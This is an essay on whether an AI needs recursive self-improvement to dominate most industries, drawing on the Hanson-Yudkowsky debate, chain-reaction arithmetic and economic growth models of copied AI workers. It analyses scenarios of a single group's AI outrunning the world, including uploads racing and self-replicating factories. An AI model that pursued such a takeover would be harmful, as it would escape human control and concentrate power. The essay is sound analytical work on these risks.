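# Whether recursive self-improvement is necessary for an AI system to take over most industries

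## What it would mean for an AI system to take over most industries

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI's improvements make it better at producing its next improvements. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and people have debated the idea since. A narrower dispute, about economics, grew out of a long exchange of blog posts in 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. They disagreed about whether an AI would need recursive self-improvement to take over most industries, that is, to do most of the work in most industries more cheaply than the alternatives. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts ("foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very fast).

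### Hanson's imaginary company

Hanson's post "Fund UberTool?", of 12 November 2008, starts from the fact that people use tools to make other tools. In his terms, tool type A "aids" tool type B if toolmakers use A when they improve B. Aiding can run in a circle, with A aiding B, B aiding C, C aiding D, and D aiding A. When the circle is short and its links are strong, the whole set can improve quickly, in what Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually end soon, and by his count no more than three in human history had effects large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

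Hanson asked his readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool Corp. The company has picked out a set of tools that can help improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on that process. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements in-house to make its own tool developers more productive. It intends to continue until it can burst out and "take over the world", by which Hanson meant that its costs would be low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

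Hanson meant UberTool more as a challenge than as a proposal. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success. Three days later, he asked people who worried about AI a related question: if UberTool's plan is not reasonable, why is it reasonable to fear that a small team of AI minds will rapidly improve itself and take over the world?

The story combines a method (the loop among the tools), a decision about ownership (keeping the improvements private) and an end state, which can occur separately. The end state depends only on costs, since UberTool wins when it can do other firms' work for less than they can. A company that bought such a tool ready-made, discovered it by chance, or built it slowly with an enormous staff would be in the same position on the day it entered the market. The story can't show whether the end state requires the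 loop, because Hanson wrote the loop into it. Cheap tools alone would also not be enough to produce the end state, because if UberTool had licensed its improvements to everyone, costs would have fallen across the same industries without a single company dominating them.

Yudkowsky's first test was size. In a comment under the post, he wrote that the venture would have to be on the order of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming too low a bar. That test did not involve self-improvement. Two weeks later, in posts of 26 and 27 November, he put self-improvement at the centre of his case, arguing that a company on the UberTool plan would outrun the rest of the world only if its improvements compounded, with each one leading to further improvements worth more than itself (a multiplier, k, above 1).

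A reader of the second of these posts, "Total Nano Domination", objected, asking why Yudkowsky was "assuming that sustainable cycles of self-improvement are necessary" to build an UberTool that will take over most industries. The reader's counterexample was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national computing programme of the 1980s. They considered it a credible attempt at an UberTool, even though it made little use of recursive self-improvement beyond such things as designing new electronics on existing computers, and did not rely on human-level AI (AI that can do the work of a skilled person at a comparable or lower cost). They also asked why, if that project was credible, the tools of Douglas Engelbart were not. Hanson had offered Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as the nearest thing to a real UberTool. Hanson and Yudkowsky do not address the reader's question in the exchange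 that the 2013 book reprints after the post, where they discuss how much a one-day lead in emulating human brains would be worth.

The example is weaker evidence than the reader wanted. To show that the route was credible, the comment cited the extensive discussion at the time of the project's political implications. That discussion shows that informed people thought the route was open, not that it was. Still, the claim that takeover requires self-improvement is hard to establish, because it means that every route without self-improvement fails. No number of successes *with* self-improvement would prove this, and one working route without it would refute the claim.

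The objection came up again. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger report that the AI researcher Richard Ngo pressed Yudkowsky in a later conversation on why he had spent so much time on the subject.

Some of the disagreement in 2008 may have come from different meanings of "take over the world". Hanson explained the phrase as dominating most industries, while Yudkowsky often meant something closer to conquest. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky observed that computers never gave any country the supreme military advantage that the atomic bomb briefly gave the United States. He added that a group with self-replicating machines would still need weapons, surveillance or some other means to govern. A company could undercut most of the world's accountants, hauliers and chipmakers without governing anybody. If dominating most industries is easier than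 conquest, an argument that conquest requires self-improvement may not apply to it.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

The question also changes with the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complain that writers use the term in several ways, often inconsistently.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement includes any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Smiths make hammers with hammers, and programmers write new programming languages in old ones. News reports in 2026 often used the term in roughly this way. When Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, said in May that it saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this recursive self-improvement. The reader's counterexample fails under this definition,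 since the Fifth Generation engineers used computers to design computers. But the claim that takeover needs self-improvement then avoids the counterexample only because nearly every technology meets the condition.

A stricter definition of recursive self-improvement requires full automation. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Favaro and Clark reserve the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help. "We are not there yet", they write. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, but people still chose which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. According to Axios, Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

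Cunningham and colleagues prefer a third notion, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Their definition uses elasticity, an economics term for the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If a bakery hires 10% more bakers, keeps the same ovens, and bakes 4% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.4.

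The quantity that has to accelerate in their model is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers find ways to reach a given level of AI ability with less computation. It has risen a great deal. By one simple measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues ask what existing efficiency does to the pace of further improvement, and they trace two paths. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself when

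e₁ + (e₂ × e₃) > 1

Here e₁ is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to existing efficiency, e₂ is the elasticity of that pace with respect to AI capability, and e₃ is the elasticity of AI capability with respect to efficiency. The number of researchers and computing power stay fixed.

Some invented numbers show why 1 is the dividing line. Let e₁ be 0.5, e₂ be 0.6 and e₃ be 0.5, so that the total is 0.8. When efficiency doubles, the pace of improvement rises by only about 74%, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 13%, and it keeps falling with each further doubling. Now let AI become twice as useful in research, so that e₂ is 1.2 and the total is 1.1. The same doubling then more than doubles the pace, and the growth rate rises by about 7%, and again with the next doubling. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues puts the AI of September 2026 below the line,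 though moving towards it.

Full automation is distinct from self-sustaining acceleration and may not lead to it, although Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. An AI could take over every research task from people and still progress more slowly over time if each new idea were harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate while people kept a few of the tasks. This acceleration need not be explosive in the mathematical sense of becoming infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at every date. Infinite growth would require the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero.

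Whether a loop stays strong depends on how well its inputs can replace one another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If butter becomes 10% more expensive relative to margarine and a bakery cuts its ratio of butter to margarine by 30%, their elasticity of substitution is 3. The elasticity between flour and margarine is close to zero, so a bakery short of flour can't make up for the shortage by buying cheap margarine.

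AI research may be limited by inputs that other inputs can't easily replace. Cunningham and colleagues list several candidates, including human judgement about what to try next and the computing power used for experiments. Nobody has a good measurement of these limits, and Whitfill and Wu's 2025 attempt to estimate how far research labour and experimental computing can replace each other was inconclusive. Substitution also matters in other industries, because an AI that does nine-tenths of a trade's tasks has not taken over the trade if the remaining tenth is essential to customers and still requires people.

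AI can also improve in the familiar way, with people doing the research and companies buying more computers. Progress this way has been fast. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the supply of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Inputs growing this fast can make AI much better, and can even make progress speed up, without a self-sustaining loop. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Clark told journalists in June 2026 that AI progress would speed up in the coming years. That forecast therefore does not by itself imply self-sustaining acceleration.

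The boundary depends partly on how inputs are counted. If an AI company spends its revenue on chips that make its AI better, the chips can be counted as an outside input or as part of a loop. Cunningham and colleagues count them both ways. They hold computing power fixed in their simpler models. In a fuller one, AI earns money that buys chips and data, and in principle this financial loop could drive an acceleration even if nobody found a better algorithm. Counted that way, a firm that only reinvests its profits starts to look self-improving, which probably stretches the term further than the reader in 2008 intended.

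### Four versions of the question

An industry could be taken over by AI in general or by a single company's AI. If ten rival companies sell equally good AI accountants, AI has taken over accounting, but none of the companies has. Computers similarly spread through nearly every industry, but, as Yudkowsky himself pointed out, no person, group or country turned a lead in computing into a sustained and compounding advantage over everyone else.

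The other ambiguity is how long the takeover takes. If it happens within a few years of a system's first commercial use, rivals have little time to copy the system and customers little time to reorganise around it. Over several decades, ordinary research and investment can produce a very large improvement, but competitors can achieve one too. Combining the two distinctions gives four questions.

| | Within a few years | Eventually |
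|---|---|---|
| **One owner's AI** | Without recursive self-improvement, could one owner's AI come to dominate most industries within a few years? | Without it, could one owner's AI reach that position over decades? |
| **AI in general** | Without it, could AI from many suppliers do most of the work in most industries within a few years? | Without it, could AI from many suppliers ever do most of that work? |

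If a single owner's AI could take over most industries within a few years (the top left corner), then AI in general could too, and the longer deadlines would also be met, so every answer is yes. If AI in general couldn't do it even by the longest deadline (the bottom right), every answer is no. Otherwise, the answers in the remaining cells can differ.

Both sides of the 2008 exchange could therefore be right. Yudkowsky's argument concerned the top left corner, where one group advances faster than the rest of the world can follow. The reader set no deadline when asking about a tool that "will take over most industries".

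## The argument that sustained self-improvement is necessary

Yudkowsky gave his reasons on 26 November 2008, in reply to Hanson's suggestion that Engelbart's laboratory was the nearest thing to a real UberTool. He asked what would have happened if the laboratory had kept its tools to itself and sold only its services. In his view it would never have got far ahead of everyone else's computing technology, and his reasons apply to almost any company that tries the same plan:

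1. Most of the technological progress that a firm uses comes from outside the firm.
2. A private advantage therefore compounds only through the part of that progress that the firm makes in-house.
3. So to outrun the rest of the world, the firm's tool must replace the intellectual work that the rest of the world does.
4. Only a tool that keeps improving itself could replace that work.

The numbering is not his, and he combined the last two steps. He wrote that things would be different if the UberTool "was itself a mind" and cascades of self-improvement let it take over more and more of the world's intellectual labour.

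Ordinary trade secrets are not a counterexample to this argument. A software company that doesn't publish its code has an advantage over its rivals, but Yudkowsky called this a cherry on top of the progress the company gets from the outside world. The secret keeps the company slightly ahead while both advance at the same rate. To keep increasing its lead, the company would need to make faster progress internally than the rest of the world does.

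### How improvements add up

Yudkowsky took the multiplier k from nuclear physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms, and k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built a pile of uranium and graphite, held the reaction in check with rods that absorb neutrons, and then drew the last rod out in stages. After each early stage, the neutron count rose and levelled off. After the final stage it kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives k for that run as 1.0006, and the count would have levelled off again if k had been 0.9994.

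The same arithmetic applies to tools. Suppose that one unit of improvement causes k further units, that these cause k² more, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − k). If k is exactly 1, every round is the same size. If k is above 1, each round is larger than the last. The table counts the original improvement as the first round.

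| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | about 138,000 | none |

In *New report*, a post announcing the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked whether the process of reinvesting gains in intelligence would "die out or blow up". His standard example of gains that die out is the optimising compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so it can process its own code. This produces the same compiler, running perhaps 50% faster. A second pass gains nothing, because the faster compiler makes the same changes as the slower one, only sooner.

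He allowed one exception: some compilers might run out of time before finding every possible speed-up, and a faster version would then find a few more. If the first pass makes such a compiler 20% faster, and each gain leads to another one-fifth as large, the second pass brings the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%. This is the series above with k = 0.2, so the total can never exceed 20% divided by 0.8, or 25%.

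Yudkowsky supposed that a company's productivity rises by 50%, which leads to a further 10% rise and then a further 1%. Together, these gains (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01) make the company about 67% more productive than when it started. If the rest of the world has a thousand times as many people working on the same technology, it still does about 600 times as much work as the company.

In a post of 5 December he explained what he meant by "sustained". Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. They have used their earnings to raise their earnings to $100,500, but only once. If they instead held $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, the holding would grow by 4% a year for as long as they kept reinvesting.

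In the same post, Yudkowsky proposed a test of whether a feedback loop is strong. Engineers at Intel, the chipmaker, would get computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could use the machines but learn nothing from them. The test would measure how much faster chips improved. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months. He guessed that the future computers would shorten this to something like 17 months, and that computers from ten years earlier might lengthen it to 19. He had no inside knowledge and invited correction from anyone at Intel. If he was roughly right, chip designers in 2008 depended on computers, but better ones would not have sped up their work much.

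The result would be very different if the engineers were themselves programs running on Intel's chips. Each doubling of chip speed would halve the calendar time to the next doubling. The first would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third four and a half, and the whole infinite series would add up to only 36 months. Yudkowsky wrote a continuous version of this as

dy/dt = eʸ

where t is calendar time and y is the working time that the engineers experience. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the finite date C. He did not expect this to happen, because physics limits how fast a computer can run. A hard enough problem would also interrupt the process. If the next advance in chips took ten years of the engineers' own time, their speed would stay flat for all ten of those years.

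A k above 1 does not ensure that a company gets ahead of its competitors, though, because the speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. At a k of 1.0006, a chain reaction takes about 1,155 rounds to double. Fermi's pile took two minutes to double because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had given the same k on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. At that k, a company that took a month over each round would need 96 years to double its monthly gains.

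The rest of the world is growing too. Yudkowsky wrote that human knowledge already has a k above 1, meaning that each advance leads to more than one further advance on average. A company that wants to pull ahead must therefore compound its improvements faster than everyone else, which is harder than compounding them at all. Its growth rate would not necessarily have to keep rising, since a constant k above 1 produces growth at a steady percentage rate.

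### The share of progress made in-house

A company's k also depends on how much of the relevant work it does itself. Yudkowsky considered a company that creates only 1% of the progress it uses. If it makes its own researchers 50% more productive, its overall progress rises by 0.5%. He compared this to a pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. In symbols, let s be the in-house share, and let m be the further improvement that one unit would cause if it acted on all the progress the company uses. Then

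k = s × m

For the gains to compound, m would have to exceed 100 if s were 1%, but only 2 if s were 50%.

A gain of 0.5% is also easy to lose. Yudkowsky estimates that corporations and universities routinely waste more than 10% of their scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way.

Knowledge crosses borders in both directions, which further limits how far a leading country can pull ahead. Yudkowsky used this in 2013 to explain why the country that knows the most doesn't leave the others behind, even if knowledge makes further knowledge easier to find. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did leave chimpanzees behind, because none of their genetic improvements reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

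A company could try to raise its in-house share by hiring, but the work behind modern computing involves thousands or millions of engineers. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary tools can't replace them because such tools help with only the visible part of thinking. For example, the inventor of a word processor might expect it to make writers 20% more productive. If the inventor has overestimated tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with a typewriter, the real gain is 2%. Most of the labour is in finding good sentences and arguments, and a word processor doesn't change the parts of the brain that find them.

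On 1 December he set this out as a series of levels. The top level is the process that designs the brain, which for people is natural selection. The levels below it are, in descending order, the brain's own algorithms, methods of discovery such as science, ordinary knowledge, and particular problems such as designing a bridge. People have made enormous progress on the lower levels while their brains have stayed roughly the same for ten thousand years. An AI that could rewrite its own algorithms would connect the bottom level to the top, because designing a better mind would be one of the particular problems it could work on. Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when many other inventions have made further invention easier.

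The AI would not have to surpass people at everything before this process began. Natural selection produced the human brain without any understanding, so a program with modest insight and a lot of computing power might improve itself. In 2013 Yudkowsky guessed that the threshold lay far above an improved compiler but well below an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann that thought faster than any human and about many things at once. Until an AI reached the threshold, human programmers would have to supply most of the improvements.

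### Control of the supply chain

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky added that a company relies on outsiders for physical supplies as well as research. A group that writes better software still buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a power company. As long as other firms make the chips and generate the power, the group can't improve the chips or lower the price of the power. If it keeps its software secret, those firms can't use the software to do so either. The secrecy that the UberTool plan requires therefore holds down k.

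Owning the factories would have helped Engelbart, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would have been enough, because using computers to make computers did not give a large enough advantage. Yudkowsky's example of a tool that contains its own supply chain was the nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that assembles products atom by atom. It could build solar cells for its energy, take materials from its surroundings and make more nanofactories, so its owners could reinvest their gains without relying on the world economy.

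He didn't think that such a machine had to appear suddenly. A machine might make 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive chip from elsewhere. The arithmetic is like that of the chain reaction. If each machine can make 90% of the next one by value, outside parts worth one machine are enough to build ten. At 99% they are enough to build a hundred, and the limit disappears only at 100%. If 25 countries were racing towards that point, no country would suddenly become the sole owner of self-replicating machines. The leader might have machines that needed only raw materials from the environment, while several others had machines that needed prepared materials.

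Factories also need designs. People control every bit in a computer, yet software still takes millions of programmers to write. Products built atom by atom would need similar design work, so a country with nanofactories might still depend on the world's engineers. For this reason, Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive without giving anyone a sudden advantage.

He thought the danger was greater once a group controlled both its manufacturing and its research. He imagined several states racing to create uploads, which are human minds emulated on computers. In his scenario, nanotechnology has already made computers so powerful that the first uploads think 10,000 times as fast as people. One team's uploads are ready to do research a day before its rivals' are, which gives them a lead of about 27 years at that speed. Within an hour, or about a year for the uploads, they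 may have raised their speed to 100,000 times that of a human. Within another hour, or about ten more years for them, they may have reached a million times.

Even a lead of fifty minutes could matter in this world. Suppose one state finds a way to make its uploads think 50% faster, and its rivals find the same method fifty minutes later. Fifty minutes is about a year at the uploads' speed, so the state gains an extra half-year of research, in which its uploads may find further improvements. In the computing industry of 2008, by contrast, a 50% improvement in a laboratory had little immediate effect because somebody had to build a factory first.

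Yudkowsky did not think this future would happen, and the result depends on its details. If developers had created uploads while computers were still slow, the first ones might have run at a hundredth of human speed and given their owners no special advantage. If the states had traded most of their research, a 50% gain in one of them would not have cascaded far. The example makes a good case that small leads become more dangerous as each group does more for itself, but it is weaker evidence that groups will stop trading.

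### Leads that do not come from self-improvement

In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky also conceded that somebody might take over the world with a nanofactory sent back from the future, if it came with a library of designs for things like fusion generators and surveillance bacteria. He thought a modern computer sent back to 1950 would not be enough, even in Soviet hands, because its owners would have no chip factories. The nanofactory can copy itself, but the copies are no better than the original, and the designs are other people's work. A large enough lead, combined with control of the supply chain, might therefore be enough for a takeover even if the tool never improved.

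Similarly, in the race between uploads, the first team's one-day lead gives its uploads 27 years of subjective time at their starting speed, before they improve themselves at all.

Yudkowsky could answer that nobody receives gifts from the future, and that in practice only self-improvement could produce so large a lead. He may be right, but his premises don't establish this, because they show only that a 50% gain dies out. A tool that made a company's staff 2,000 times as productive would put the company ahead of a world with a thousand times as many people, even if the tool never led to another improvement.

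He named other sources of sudden leads. On 24 November he wrote that programmers with an insight into intelligence might gain a discontinuous advantage over those without it. On 2 December he called self-improvement the biggest of several reasons to expect a jump, and noted that the arrival of human intelligence was a break with the past even without self-improvement. Humans outcompeted other animals without redesigning their own brains. This precedent is imperfect because chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, while a company's rivals can often copy its products or hire its staff.

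Yudkowsky weakened the fourth step himself in 2013. Counting all the neurons in all human brains suggests that an AI would need about 10²⁶ operations per second to compete with humanity. He thought this figure was much too high because most people are not scientists, and scientists spend much of their time on other things, duplicate one another's learning, and can exchange ideas only through slow channels such as speech. He therefore suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match humanity's effort on the relevant problems. On that view, a company whose software was about as efficient as the human brain could buy a replacement for the outside world's research.

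The estimate combines several guesses, and some of the evidence for it is weak. One piece of evidence was a 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. Yudkowsky took the result as a sign that human minds combine poorly, but he conceded in a footnote that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions.

Dominating the world's industries also differs from outrunning the world, because dominance depends only on costs, so a company's lead does not have to grow. If a company produced 67% more than its rivals for the same money, its costs would be 40% lower, and it could undercut them in many trades as long as they didn't catch up. Yudkowsky's 67% refers to the people who develop tools, so it isn't evidence that such a cost advantage is available in haulage or accounting. But his argument is mostly about whether a lead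 will widen, not how wide it needs to be.

With enough time, even a modest difference in growth could be enough. Yudkowsky's own example was the investor Warren Buffett, who had earned higher returns than the economy at large for many years. A company that started with one ten-thousandth of world output and grew by 10% a year, while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, would match the rest after about 140 years. That is a very long time to keep growing that much faster, but the calculation does not depend on the company's tools improving themselves.

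Yudkowsky had another reason to discount these routes. On 3 December he wrote that, on his analysis, programmers should not be able to push an AI to human level and somewhat beyond without setting off an intelligence explosion, because an AI that capable would come to understand its own workings and begin to redesign itself. If he was right, self-improvement would accompany almost any takeover by AI, but the takeover might not depend on it. If an AI could already undercut most industries before it began to improve itself, self-improvement would only make the takeover faster.

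Commercial success could even come before sustained self-improvement and help to cause it. In his post of 2 December, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that was improving itself too slowly to matter. It might then find an application with almost unlimited demand and use the income to rent huge amounts of computing power, which could push its k above 1. The AI would not yet dominate most industries at that point.

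His argument is strongest for a small group that starts level with its rivals, makes moderate gains and wants to overtake everyone within a few years. It does not apply to AI in general, because no supplier has to outrun the others. In 2013 Yudkowsky described a future, roughly attributing the view to Hanson, in which AI improves mainly through the efforts of the whole world economy and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. In that future, AI labour still becomes cheaper and makes up a growing share of the economy. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that one project would win, mostly because he expected very large returns from self-improvement. Even if he was right about those returns, AI might be able to take over most industries without self-improvement.

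## The argument that many human-level AI workers would be enough

On this argument, AI that reached human level could take over most industries through numbers alone, even if nobody improved its design again. If a machine can do a skilled person's work at a comparable cost, its owner can get twice the work by building a second machine to the same design.

A company with one human-level AI engineer and enough hardware could run a million copies of it, and none would have to be better than the first. This argument contradicts the last step of Yudkowsky's case, that only a self-improving tool could replace the intellectual work of the outside world.

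### Growth by copying

In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025), Trammell and Korinek work out how copying AI workers would affect an economy. At present, production needs both machines and workers. A bakery that buys a second oven can't bake much more bread without a second baker, and across the economy the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is no higher than 1. Sustained growth therefore depends on technology that makes workers more productive, and that technology has advanced by about 2% a year in rich countries.

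Now suppose that machines can do everything that workers do. In the simplest case, total output is

Y = AK + BL

where L is the number of workers, B is what each worker produces in a year, K is the number of machines and A is what each machine produces. Since machines can now build machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Leaving aside any machines that people build, the stock grows at the rate

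sA − d

where s is the share of output that the owners spend on new machines and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. If each machine produces the equivalent of 0.6 machines a year, the owners reinvest half of that, and a tenth of the machines wear out, the stock grows by 20% a year. It keeps growing at 20% for as long as those three numbers stay the same. The number of workers can't grow like this, so labour's share of output, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero. The process fails only if people save too little, or if machines wear out before they have paid for their own replacements.

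The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how long a takeover by AI in general might take. It gives the years until machines supply larger shares of output, assuming that they start at 1%, that human output grows by 2% a year, and that all growth compounds continuously.

| Growth of machine output | Half of output | 90% of output | 99% of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 26 years | 38 years | 51 years |
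| Doubling every year | 7 years | 10 years | 14 years |

In the slower case, machines would supply only about 6% of output after ten years, so people could easily miss the start of the process. Trammell and Korinek see no sign of it in economic data up to 2025, because growth was not speeding up and machines and labour still complemented each other.

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. If that continued, a world that could run 270 million AIs in one year could run about 540 million the next. But people still build and run the chip factories, so the trend does not show that AI can multiply itself at that speed.

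Better designs would make the takeover faster. If A rose as well, output would grow faster than exponentially. In Trammell and Korinek's example, the robots double in number in the first year and triple in the second. But labour's share falls towards zero whether or not A rises.

Machines don't have to be perfect substitutes for people, either. Any elasticity of substitution above 1 has the same effect on labour's share, and with imperfect substitutes wages can rise quickly at the same time. Motor vehicles took over most of the work horses did, but total spending on horses has never come close to zero. People could likewise keep working, and even earn more than before, in an economy where AI did nearly all the work.

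Labour's share of income could become small across the whole economy without AI quite having taken over most industries. Machines might become good at building other machines while remaining poor substitutes for people in restaurants and nurseries. Trammell and Korinek describe a special case in which self-replicating machines make the economy grow very fast and labour's share of income does not fall. They set it aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution in consumer goods to be exactly 1.

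They also find that machines that can copy themselves have a more dependable effect on growth than machines that can improve themselves. Under almost any standard assumptions, automating production is enough to accelerate growth dramatically, but automating research alone may not be, because new ideas get harder to find. Based on one well-known estimate of how much harder, if the population grows by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. The estimates for software and computer chips are much more favourable to self-improvement.

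Some writers count the growth of industry as self-improvement too. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. But if each new factory is a copy of the last one, calling this growth self-improvement stretches the term, as it would for a firm that only reinvests its profits.

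### Machines that are too expensive at first

The first machine able to do all of a person's work might cost far more than employing the person. Trammell and Korinek show that the machine could become cheaper than the worker without its price falling, because ordinary technical progress raises wages. Suppose the machine costs $200,000 a year and the worker earns $50,000. If wages grow by 2% a year, they will pass the machine's cost after about 70 years.

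In their model, firms start to build such machines when

equipment per worker > p × α/(1 − α)

where p is the price of a machine and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of ordinary equipment. With α at one-third, the threshold is half the price of a machine. Equipment per worker rises as the economy grows, so it eventually crosses any fixed threshold. After that, labour's share begins to fall towards zero, as before.

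Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably happen eventually, provided that people can build machines to do all work at some cost, however high. This is a strong answer to one of the four versions of the question, whether AI from many suppliers could ever do most of the work in most industries. Their model requires technology to keep improving, but only as it has for two centuries, with people doing the research.

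Copying also uses land, energy and metals. If these are in fixed supply and technology doesn't improve, each new machine has fewer resources to work with, and output approaches a ceiling. The ceiling may be extremely high, because natural resources account for less than 5% of income. Suppose the share stays at 5% and investment starts at twice the amount needed to replace worn-out machines. The number of machines could then grow by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, before levelling off.

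In this version of the model, output has no ceiling if technology keeps improving. With technology advancing by 1% a year, long-run growth would be about 1.5% a year if machines received a third of income, as they do now, and 20% if they received 95%. Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will stop growth soon, since sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. They allow that resources could eventually become a harder limit.

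### The value of ordinary labour

Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about research, because that is where improvements come from. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute that emphasis in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect AI to raise output mainly by doing enormous numbers of ordinary jobs.

Erdil and Barnett's evidence comes from the American economy, where output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. By official estimates, research by private firms contributed 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett add roughly the same for public research. Research therefore accounts for about 20% of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

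Erdil and Barnett then compare how much more labour and more research would each raise output. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, which they think is probably five times the elasticity for research. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research. An AI that could do either kind of work would therefore have a much larger market outside research. They think broad automation could make the economy grow ten times as fast as today, or faster, because the extra output would pay for more equipment and give people and machines more practice.

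The 20% figure probably understates the importance of research. Firms often buy new equipment because research has made it better, yet the calculation attributes the gain to the equipment. Research accounts for about half of the growth that did not come from extra equipment. Erdil and Barnett also consider the extreme case in which research explains all of that growth. The elasticity for research then rises to about 0.3, half the figure for labour instead of a fifth. Their conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

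The historical data also come from research by people, who take decades to train and can't be copied. Critics think automated researchers could escape these limits. They also distinguish economic value from strategic value, arguing that a country that automated research on chips and weapons might gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices, even if its output grew less. They point out that the essay considers a feedback loop in AI software but not one in chip design.

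The essay partly answers the first objection. Programming tools and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without causing explosive scientific progress, and both human and AI researchers need experiments. Erdil and Barnett expect that even after AI takes over research completely, it will speed up technological progress mainly through other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments depend on. The objection about strategic value seems right, but it mostly concerns conquest rather than dominating industries.

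These figures are about where human-level AI would be most useful, and none of them shows that developers can build it without self-improvement. Erdil and Barnett separately predict that AI will take over many routine jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job.

### Hanson's growth model and brain emulations

Ten years before he wrote about UberTool, Hanson (1998) presented a simple growth model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, in which machines that could replace human labour raised growth rates tenfold or more. A later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. The economy in this model grows by 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 years, until machines can replace people, and then by 45% a year, doubling every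 18 months.

The machines in Hanson's model do not improve themselves. Computers get cheaper at a rate he assumes, and investors build as many machine workers as they can profitably use. In another version, people insist on human service for some jobs, perhaps for status, so human labour keeps a fifth of its former weight. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

Most of this growth, however, comes from the falling price of computers rather than from copying alone. If computers stop getting cheaper on the day that machines become good enough, Hanson's formula gives growth of only about 4.3% a year, the same as before. He assumed strong diminishing returns, so each extra copy of the same machine adds less to output than the last.

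Machines would still take over most of the work in this slower version. Total labour would grow by 4.3% a year and the human population by 1.5%, so machines would make up half of the workforce after about 24 years and 90% after about 81. Copying AI workers can therefore lead to a takeover of most industries without an economic explosion.

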